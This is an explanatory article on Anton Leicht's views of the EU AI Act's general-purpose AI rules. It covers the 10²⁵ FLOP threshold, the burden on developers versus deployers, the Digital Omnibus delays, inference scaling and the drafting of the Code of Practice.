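# Anton Leicht on the EU AI Act, its general-purpose AI rules and the Code of Practice

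## Leicht's writings on the Act and what the Act requires of general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of it covers particular uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Separate articles cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies build into their own products. These articles put duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In July 2025 the Commission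 published a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they meet these duties.

Anton Leicht, who writes the newsletter *Threading the Needle* on the politics of AI, has commented on these rules since 2023. He has argued that developers should carry the burden of regulation, that the Act repeatedly targeted technology that had already changed, and that the Act's political harm to AI safety advocates (people who want policy to limit severe risks from advanced AI) outweighs the benefit it can bring them.

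### Leicht's career and his texts on the Act

Leicht says he advised on economic, geoeconomic and energy policy in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and then worked on political analysis and lobbying in Berlin and Brussels for the consultancy Berlin Global Advisors. At the think tank KIRA (Center for AI Risks and Impacts), he did strategy, research and political outreach on AI policy in Germany and the EU. He is now a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he studies the political economy of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht*. He comes to the Act from a background in politics and lobbying, and he writes more about who pays for a rule and who will vote for it than about its legal detail.

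He has not devoted a newsletter post to the Act or the Code, as far as the titles show. None of the posts in *Threading the Needle* from December 2025 to early June 2026 names either in its title, and neither do those under the newsletter's *Political Strategy* and *AI & Politics* headings from earlier in 2025. His analysis has to be assembled from one essay, which he co-wrote before the law was final, and from passages in pieces about other things. In date order:

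- November 2023: *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, by Leicht and Dominik Hermle, defends duties for developers on economic grounds. The trade site 4Hoteliers carried Leicht and Hermle's text on 23 November, while negotiators were still settling the Act.
- Around the summer of 2024: *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role In Their Own Governance*, again by Leicht and Hermle, cites the Act in passing as a law that the largest AI companies fought behind closed doors.
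- Autumn 2024: *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* deals with a California bill on frontier AI safety that the state's governor had just vetoed. In an aside, Leicht notes existing doubts about the EU's authority to regulate frontier AI.
- 3 December 2024: *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an article for Tech Policy Press, contains his fullest remarks on the Act's political cost and its reach.
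- 17 February 2025: *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* does not name the Act, but Leicht warns safety advocates there against pressing for the fullest possible enforcement of existing rules "in Europe".
- 1 July 2025: *A Moving Target* has one paragraph on the Act, its compute threshold and the Code.

These texts differ in weight. Only the first is entirely about the Act, and it discusses a draft. The last appeared nine days before the Commission published the final Code, so Leicht's remark there that the Code had become necessary as an "adjustment" is not an assessment of the final version.

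Leicht has since turned to other subjects. The newsletter's 2026 titles concern jobs, AI summits, calls for a pause, and what he calls middle powers, countries that must import the most capable AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he discussed whether American allies should develop their own open models. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published on 15 September, addresses American AI companies' call for slower development. Leicht's answers there concern an industry standard for pacing, outside evaluators and the US government's role.

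### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), lawmakers added them because such models attracted attention during the negotiations. The European Parliament had wanted an article 28b on "foundation models", the term used in the 2023 debate for much the same thing. Leicht and Hermle defended that article. The enacted rules, in Articles 51 to 56, differ from the Parliament's draft.

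Under Article 3(63), a model counts as general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. This applies however the provider places the model on the market. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act also distinguishes a model from the "AI system" that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the model GPT-4.

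Leicht uses "deployer" more broadly than the Act does, for any business that builds on or uses somebody else's model. In the Act, a deployer is only someone who uses an AI system under their own authority and for non-private activity. The Act calls a start-up that builds an application on another company's model and sells it a "downstream provider", which has its own duties and rights.

The Act's heavier rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to whatever others build on the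 model.

Since nobody can read such capabilities off a model directly, Article 51 supplies a proxy. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once the computation that went into training the model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Engineers commonly estimate the training computation *C* from the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens *D* (the word fragments in the training text):

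*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. The total excludes the computation that the finished model uses to answer users, and much of Leicht's later criticism depends on this exclusion. In July 2025, *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33.

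A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

It can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to weigh:

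- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training computation;
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, and its results on benchmarks;
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access, and its number of registered end-users.

The Commission may also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a full new law. The threshold was still in place after the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law. Verfassungsblog (2026) described the threshold as the current test on 1 September 2026.

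### What providers must do

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office.

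Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more:

- Evaluation: the provider must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
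- Risk mitigation: it must assess possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, and reduce them.
- Incident reporting: it must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Cybersecurity: it must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

Most of this language is general. Article 55 does not set a level of danger at which a provider must hold a model back, or name the tests a model has to pass. Prović, an officer at the AI Office, says lawmakers deliberately kept the wording broad so that it would still apply after new developments, and left the detail to the Code and later technical standards.

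### Timetable, supervision and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All six texts above predate August 2025, so Leicht was judging rules that no company yet had to follow.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its powers over providers began on 2 August 2026. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it can request documents and information, evaluate models, demand that a provider comply or reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal or recall, and impose fines. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel can warn the AI Office of a risk. Downstream providers, the businesses on whose behalf Leicht and Hermle argued in 2023, can lodge formal complaints against their suppliers.

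Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million.

The Digital Omnibus postponed a different part of the Act, the obligations for high-risk AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. The package also widened the AI Office's role in general-purpose AI. The office alone now supervises AI systems that run on a model from the same provider or corporate group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so one authority oversees both a developer's model and the developer's own products built on it. By October 2026, *The EU AI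 Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

The Code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two spell out duties under Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third spells out those under Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

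Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign. The Code is one way for a provider to show that it meets those duties. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, and Prović expects such companies to face closer scrutiny, which makes the Code the practical route for most. Signing does not bring a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, the detailed technical norms that European standards bodies draw up and that can take years to finish. Following the Code's Copyright chapter also does not settle whether a provider has complied with EU copyright law, which remains a question for the courts.

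Signatories also had a grace period for the first year. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission indicated that the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith, and would help them comply instead of accusing them of a breach. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry question how voluntary a code on such terms is. The grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Signing can still matter after that date, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

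## Who should carry the burden: the economic case for regulating developers

In November 2023, negotiations on the AI Act deadlocked over Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal for binding duties on developers of foundation models. The wording kept changing, but according to Leicht and Hermle, all versions would have made developers share the work of keeping AI output safe and legal with the businesses that bring AI to customers, instead of leaving it all to them. For example, a developer might have to test a model for misuse before release, or accept liability for harm from blatant security gaps.

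France and Germany led the resistance to regulating foundation models. National officials spoke against any such rules at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November. The Parliament's side reportedly walked out two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Italy took the same position, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. France and Germany proposed that developers regulate themselves in a "non-paper", an informal discussion document, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

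They objected that compliance costs might stop two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, just as they were raising money and hoping to catch up with the American leaders. OpenAI, Google and Meta could absorb the same costs and entrench their lead. Leicht and Hermle replied that rules on developers would be good for Europe's economy.

### Few developers, many deployers

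Their argument starts from the expectation that, with or without Article 28b, Europe would have few developers at the global frontier and a great many deployers.

In 2023 the gap was already wide. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users, while Leicht and Hermle could find hardly any substantial consumer product that ran on a Mistral or Aleph Alpha model. Aleph Alpha compared its best public model only with the original GPT-3 of 2020, which put it three years behind. Mistral's newest model compared well only with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which the essay calls the weakest. This undersells Mistral, because Meta had also released a smaller version with 7 billion parameters. Mistral's model had about 7 billion too, so it was matching a model nearly twice its size.

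The two authors expected the gap to widen for lack of compute, data and talent. They put the cost of running a cluster to train a model like GPT-4 above $1 billion. Aleph Alpha had just announced pledges of €500 million, while Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI that year. Subsidies could not easily make up the difference. A large European microelectronics programme totalled €8.1 billion for 56 companies, or about €145 million each. Even with all of that money on top of its pledges, Aleph Alpha would have had €8.6 billion, roughly what Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

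Meta could train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and no European company owned a similar source of data. A large user base produces new data, which improves the model and attracts more users. The best European researchers also tended to leave for North America or Britain, and many who stayed worked for Amazon or Meta.

The forecast has held for frontier models but looks too gloomy about Mistral. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, led a €1.7 billion investment round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. That is a bigger business than the "small suite of somewhat technologically outdated models" that the essay predicted for Europe, though a valuation is a poor measure of market share. Aleph Alpha fits the forecast better. In 2024 it shifted from competing on large general models to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI.

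Leicht has kept to this premise. At a Carnegie conference in May 2026, he called scale Europe's "first big problem" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In his newsletter post *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, online by early February 2026, he also treats building up European computing capacity and frontier models as economically unwise.

Some defenders of Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued more modestly that European developers could occupy a niche, selling specialised models or models that comply especially well with EU law. Leicht and Hermle thought this was realistic but did not consider it a reason to drop Article 28b. Niche models are hardly a strategic technology on the level of semiconductors. Companies that sell compliance should welcome rules that make it valuable, and if the rules covered only the largest models, they would not apply to niche suppliers anyway.

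### One safety effort or a hundred

Leicht and Hermle also argue that regulating developers lowers the total cost. If one model serves 100 deployers, rules on the developer require one safety effort instead of 100. The developer can also do some of the work better. Only the developer chooses the training data, where many privacy problems are best addressed. It also knows its model's weak points and can build in safeguards during training, when they are cheaper and more reliable than later modifications.

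The essay gives no cost figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose a central safety programme costs the developer €5 million, and a deployer that gets no help from the developer spends €200,000 making its application compliant.

| Share of deployers' work that the developer's programme replaces | Developer's cost | Cost per deployer | Total for 100 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | €0 | €200,000 | €20 million |
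| All of it | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |
| Half | €5 million | €100,000 | €15 million |
| A tenth | €5 million | €180,000 | €23 million |

In general, with *n* deployers, a programme that costs *F* and a saving of *s* for each deployer, duties on the developer lower the total cost only if

*n* × *s* > *F*

With 100 deployers, each has to save more than €50,000, a quarter of its original cost. The essay's example matches the second row, where the developer's work replaces everything. That can't be quite right, because a developer cannot test a recruitment tool its customer has not built yet.

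Europe could gain even where the total cost rises. In the last row, the developer, probably an American company, pays the €5 million, and 100 European deployers together save €2 million. Leicht and Hermle also argue that Europe would benefit even if the burden merely moved from deployers to developers, because it has so many more deployers. But the developer may raise its prices. If it recovered the full €5 million from these 100 customers, each would pay €50,000 more to save €20,000.

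The number of customers also matters. A small developer with ten deployers would have to save each of them more than €500,000 to justify the same programme, but each deployer spends only €200,000. A smaller model may need a cheaper programme, but much of the cost is probably fixed. This difference in scale is a better argument for sparing Mistral and Aleph Alpha than the hope that they would overtake OpenAI, and the essay does not address it.

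### The cost of switching models

Duties on developers should also make it easier for deployers to change supplier, according to Leicht and Hermle. Models fail in different ways, so a deployer that has to make its own application safe will fit its filters and tests to the model it uses. If it changes models, it has to redo much of that work, and perhaps retrain the new model for its purposes. Suppose a rival's model would save the deployer €150,000. The deployer won't switch if it then has to repeat €200,000 of compliance work, but it will if the developer's safeguards have cut that work to €100,000. New suppliers can then win customers more easily, and existing ones have less power to raise prices.

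Leicht and Hermle use the same reasoning to answer people who would rather regulate deployers and rely on market demand to make developers supply safe models. They doubt that deployers who can't easily leave a developer have much leverage over it. They add that developers may prefer a more capable model to a more compliant one as long as no law forces them to choose compliance.

Competition depends on more than switching. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, finds that the market for the most advanced models tends strongly towards concentration, and points to the fixed costs of training. A compulsory safety programme is another fixed cost. It may help a new developer win customers while also making it more expensive to become one. France and Germany had worried about this, and the essay mentions their worry but doesn't really answer it.

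### The tiered approach

By late November negotiators were discussing a compromise that would regulate only the largest models. Leicht and Hermle called this much better than no regulation, but argued that a tiered law would be "either somewhat inefficient or somewhat unsafe". If deployers had to do extra compliance work whenever they used a small, unregulated model, they would avoid small models, and the exemption would fail to protect the companies it was meant for. Without that extra work, applications on small models could produce harmful output with little legal recourse.

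Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. In *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, Philip Fox (2023), then an analyst at KIRA, the think tank where Leicht also worked, called the result the right step "but with gaps". The final text is also tiered, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes, but unlike the scheme in the essay, it applies its basic duties (Article 53) to small models as well.

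But those duties mostly concern information and copyright. Article 55's testing and risk-reduction requirements, which are closer to what Leicht and Hermle wanted done centrally, do not apply to small models.

The law is therefore closer to "somewhat unsafe" than to "somewhat inefficient". A company that sells recruitment software has the same legal duties whether it builds on a small model or one of the largest, so the Act gives it little reason to avoid Mistral. But if an application falls outside the high-risk list and runs on a small model, the Act may not require anyone to evaluate the model for harmful output. General law, such as data protection law, still applies.

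The open-source exemption widens the gap, because businesses that build on an open model may not get the information that other providers owe their customers. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat the exemption as a strategic problem between the company that creates a general model and the one that adapts it to a specific task. They note that the definition of an open-source foundation model is still ambiguous, so it is unclear which deployers would go without that information.

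### Whether duties on developers relieve deployers

The cost argument depends on the assumption that when developers do compliance work, deployers no longer have to do it. The essay barely defends this assumption, though some in the industry shared part of it. The German AI Association (2023) wanted companies along the value chain to share the burden, since most are deployers, often small firms with few resources for compliance. It also warned that deployers struggle when a model's documentation is insufficient.

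But the Act mostly adds duties instead of moving them. A company that sells a high-risk system must meet all the requirements for one, however thoroughly the developer has tested the underlying model. The developer's tests under the systemic-risk rules concern large-scale harm, so an employer learns little from them about whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants fairly. The law is probably well below the row of the table in which the developer replaces half the work.

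The division into developers and deployers is too simple as well. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates four groups: providers of the model, companies that fine-tune it, companies that integrate it into products, and deployers. A small European firm in the middle of that chain may both benefit from its supplier's duties and owe duties to its customers.

The most direct help is in Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

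A related duty has a large loophole. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not make that change. A cautious provider can say so in its terms of use. The Omnibus also postponed Article 25, so deployers will wait until December 2027 at the earliest for the provisions that come closest to what Leicht and Hermle promised them.

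### The clock-stop and the Digital Omnibus

The economic objection returned soon after the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited the Act as an onerous regulatory barrier in his report on European competitiveness, according to Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. The European Commission then announced a series of simplification initiatives, including one for digital law. The Silicon Continent blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* puts the objection starkly, arguing that the Act and the EU's data protection law together will make Europe miss the transformation that AI brings.

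In mid-2025 more than forty European chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, and the Commission rejected the idea in July, according to the training company AI CERTs. Airbus and Mistral were among the companies behind the letter. A halt to the whole Act would have delayed the general-purpose duties, which were about to apply. The alliance also fits badly with the picture from 2023, because Airbus, a deployer in Leicht's sense, joined Mistral, a developer, in asking for a pause rather than for stricter rules on developers.

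In November 2025 the Commission proposed a narrower delay as part of the Digital Omnibus. Bundling it with other changes was risky, as Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, explained: unless lawmakers finished by 2 August 2026, the original high-risk rules would apply for a few months and then lapse again. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* dates final adoption to 29 June 2026, and the regulation took effect six days before the deadline. The main results for the dispute over burdens were these:

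| Part of the Act | Outcome |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | Duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Duties postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose AI providers (Articles 53 and 55) | Unchanged |
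| Codes of practice (Article 56) | The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, but can no longer approve it by an implementing act |

The amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so they leave the classification of general-purpose models and their providers' duties unchanged. The National Law Review therefore warned companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause. Developers kept their duties and downstream businesses got relief, which on paper is close to what Leicht and Hermle wanted in 2023. But the relief came from postponing the downstream rules, and developers took over none of the work.

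The case for delay was mainly practical. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the tech industry's association, pointed out that the technical standards for high-risk systems would not be ready in time, guidance was missing and several member states were still setting up their authorities. Lawmakers accepted much the same reasons in the European Union's amending regulation. These are good reasons to postpone the high-risk rules, but weaker ones to postpone the general-purpose rules, since providers already had a Code of Practice for those and a supervisor in the AI Office.

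Critics replied that deregulation mainly helps the companies that already dominate. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* makes that argument about AI rules in both the US and the EU. Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) argued that Europe's technological sovereignty depends on investment and its own digital infrastructure, and that Europe would lose democratic oversight and credibility by deregulating. The scale of lobbying gives the critics some support. The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited in PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*.

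The reply is most convincing about duties on model providers, because the largest providers are American and their European customers would have to make up for missing safeguards. The 2023 essay makes essentially the same argument. The reply is less convincing about the delay that lawmakers adopted, because the delay also benefits the many European companies that make or use high-risk systems.

Leicht appears to have taken no public side on the clock-stop or the Omnibus. In his post on middle powers, he writes that enforcement "has been delayed numerous times" and lists this among the signs that the Act is doing badly, but he does not say whether the delays were right. The remark fits the general-purpose rules poorly, because lawmakers had not yet adopted the Omnibus when he wrote it, and the Commission's powers over model providers later began on the date originally set. He adds that the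 Act's weaknesses apply least to its rules for general-purpose AI.

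## Whether the rules aim at the right technology, and what the Code of Practice repairs

Leicht was harsher about the same general-purpose AI rules in *A Moving Target*, his post of 1 July 2025. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht welcomed the vote but thought the debate had overlooked a real question about when it is too early to regulate a technology that changes this quickly. The EU AI Act is his main example of regulating too early.

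In Leicht's account, lawmakers first regulated AI systems deployed for particular uses. When general-purpose models became the centre of the field, lawmakers added a last-minute provision with a compute threshold and duties to meet before release. Developers then turned to inference scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers, and to releasing models in frequent updates. Leicht writes that these changes made the threshold and the pre-release duties "onerous and confusing", so the Code of Practice had to adjust them.

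He expects this to happen again, because nobody can reliably see such a shift coming. The same chips can train a model or run it, so public data about computing clusters would not have revealed the move to reasoning models. Some research breakthroughs become known only when a company ships the product. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe, but a sudden jump in ability could cause harm before the statistics are available. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough for comprehensive AI regulation, though he still favours smaller measures such as transparency rules. His position has changed since November 2023, when he and Hermle wanted binding duties on developers of foundation models, large and small, but the post does not mention the change.

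### What lawmakers added late

Leicht has the order of events right. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use, and the European Parliament's research service lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes the Council and the Parliament made to it.

But member states were already discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and their joint position of December 2022 had a separate title on it. The Parliament's Article 28b followed in June 2023. Negotiators did not add the systemic-risk tier and its threshold of 10²⁵ operations until the last weeks of 2023.

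Leicht also calls it a threshold for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but that is too narrow. Under recital 111 of the Act, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. So it includes the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produces reasoning models. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning is over the threshold.

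Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling depend on whether the extra computation goes into serving users or into a more complex training programme inside the company. The EU threshold misses only the computation used to serve users.

The duties are also less tied to the moment of release than Leicht suggests. Article 55 does not limit evaluation and risk reduction to that moment, and recital 114 calls for testing, particularly before the first release, and for continuous assessment afterwards. Frequent updates raised the question of whether each one counts as a new model. Later in July 2025, the Commission said in guidelines that further development by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle.

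The EU had provided for codes of practice before the shift to inference scaling began. They are in Article 56 of the Act, which was published in July 2024. OpenAI released o1 two months later, and Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, a post of January 2025, dates the start of the shift to that model. Inference scaling influenced what the drafters put into the Code, but there would have been a Code anyway. The Code can adjust what the providers of the largest models have to do, but changing the threshold for which models count as the largest takes a delegated act.

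### The threshold and inference scaling

Leicht's objection does hold for the computation a model uses to answer. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. This is five times the EU threshold but only half the 10²⁶ in SB-1047, the vetoed California bill, which also required a training cost above $100 million. Writing an answer takes roughly two operations per parameter per token.

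| | Short answer | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model produces | 500 | 50,000 |
| Computation for the answer | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Computation that counts in law | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Applies | Applies |
| SB-1047 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The long answer takes a hundred times as much computation as the short one and may solve problems the short one can't, but the model's legal class stays the same. The model would have to write 1.25 billion long answers to use as much computation as its training did.

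Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a real case. Users could set how long it reasoned. In Anthropic's launch results, it solved about 23% of the problems in a well-known mathematics contest when it answered directly and about 61% when it reasoned at length. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that account, SB-1047 would not have covered it, because it fell below both the bill's compute threshold and its cost threshold.

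Later evidence supports Leicht's remark that SB-1047 would struggle to classify the frontier. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread on the announcement, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

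Kaplan's statement does not show that any Claude model falls below the EU threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is far below the Californian threshold but still twice the European one. In current American politics, the complaint about 10²⁵ is that it covers too much. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a US proposal with the same figure. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models and warned of costs for smaller developers. By Kaplan's numbers, most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times that much compute.

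Better training methods may weaken the EU threshold faster than inference scaling does. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 can produce the same model with about a third of the computation. A model that used to take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would then need only about 8 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer apply to it even though it was just as capable. Leicht's paragraph on the Act does not mention this problem.

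Researchers disagree about how much AI progress comes from inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes part of the rise in computation to models taking on larger tasks, and concludes that most of the recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. If so, training computation is still a fair guide to what a model can do.

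Defenders of the Act can also reply that the threshold is only a presumption, which the Commission can amend, supplement with other indicators or bypass by designating a model. This is a good legal answer, but the threshold was still in place in September 2026, two years after o1, and designating models one at a time is slow when companies release new ones every few months.

There is no obvious replacement either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first training stage. But as Kaplan notes, this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss training that the EU's count of operations includes. People who want much stricter limits have the same difficulty. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026)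 discusses it for a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

After the SB-1047 veto in autumn 2024, Leicht called compute thresholds politically "damaged goods". Their advocates often concede the flaws but answer that nobody has a better measure. He thought this answer was no help against opponents who would be content with no law at all. It is stronger in Europe, because the law is in force and anyone who wants to drop the threshold has to propose a replacement for the Commission to use.

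### Drafting the Code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the Code on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright. One of Bengio's vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, the founder of KIRA, where Leicht had worked.

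The chairs published drafts of the Code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the final text came out on 10 July. When Leicht called the Code a necessary adjustment, the latest public draft was almost four months old.

The list of risks shrank as the Code was drafted. The first draft named six: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By March, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that providers might consider. The final Code names four that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: the same weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over how to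 treat any they find.

The final Code has ten commitments for systemic-risk models, down from 16 in the March draft, partly because the chairs merged some. A separate commitment not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns became one example of a healthy "risk culture". The March draft provided for outsiders to assess systemic risk, but the final Code requires only that outsiders evaluate the model.

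Industry had pressed for cuts, arguing that the drafts went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected in particular to compulsory outside assessment. The legal argument has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators and recital 114 allows either internal or independent testing. A code meant to help companies fulfil a duty should not enlarge it. But Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and one can reasonably argue that for the most capable models this now includes testing by outsiders.

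As a concession, the final text lets a provider do without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that still thinks the Code asks too much doesn't have to sign it.

This complaint and Leicht's both arise because Article 55 is so general. The Code's drafters could update it without new legislation, but critics could also accuse them of making new law.

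### From framework to model report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure and leaves much of the content to the company:

1. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy on systemic risk. It defines measurable risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and plans safeguards for them. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier.
2. For each model, the company identifies the risks, tests the model, works out how harm could come about and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
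3. It compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.
4. It explains the decision in a Model Report, which normally goes to the AI Office by the time of release.
5. After release it monitors the model, reports serious incidents and keeps the report current. For its most capable models, it usually has to send an update at least every six months.

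The company must also decide who inside it is responsible for all this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, distinguishes oversight of the risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. This one commitment needed a legal analysis and a checklist 15 months after the Code came out, which suggests that its wording was not easy to follow.

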